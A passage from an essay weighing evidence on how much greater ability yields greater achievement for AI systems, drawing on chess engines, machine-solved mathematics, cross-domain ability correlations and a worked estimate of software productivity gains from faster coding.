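Chess and mathematics support the weaker version of the fourth premise, that more ability keeps bringing more achievement beyond the level of the most able person. A chess machine stronger than every grandmaster can start without one of its rooks and still win against masters, and machines have solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians couldn't. We can't tell from these cases whether each further step in ability brings at least as much achievement as the one before. In chess, the answer depends on the time allowed and the opponent's mistakes, and in mathematics nobody can say how much the machines' ability has increased.

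Human evidence was a worse guide to which abilities go together. At a correlation of 0.35 between domains, someone five SDs above average in one will typically outscore about 96% of people in another. We would expect a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be a good judge of many other things, and certainly hard to beat with a trick that amateurs can learn. Machines don't have to follow this pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because TASTE compares models with experienced researchers rather than average people, but being ahead of experts in mathematics clearly hasn't put AI ahead of experts in judging research.

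None of these systems is a superintelligence, because none greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Leela and KataGo can each play only one kind of game. The language models are much broader, but they have only roughly matched the best human forecasters and are worse than researchers at choosing questions.

The modest effects of such systems may therefore understate what a machine ahead of people in every domain could do. A system that only writes code faster leaves people to do everything else. If the estimate for software is right, making coding, which is 36% of the work, 2.8 times faster adds 30% to releases, while making all of the work 2.8 times faster would add 180%. That gain would be smaller if some of the work were waiting for customers to test the software or for a regulator to approve it.
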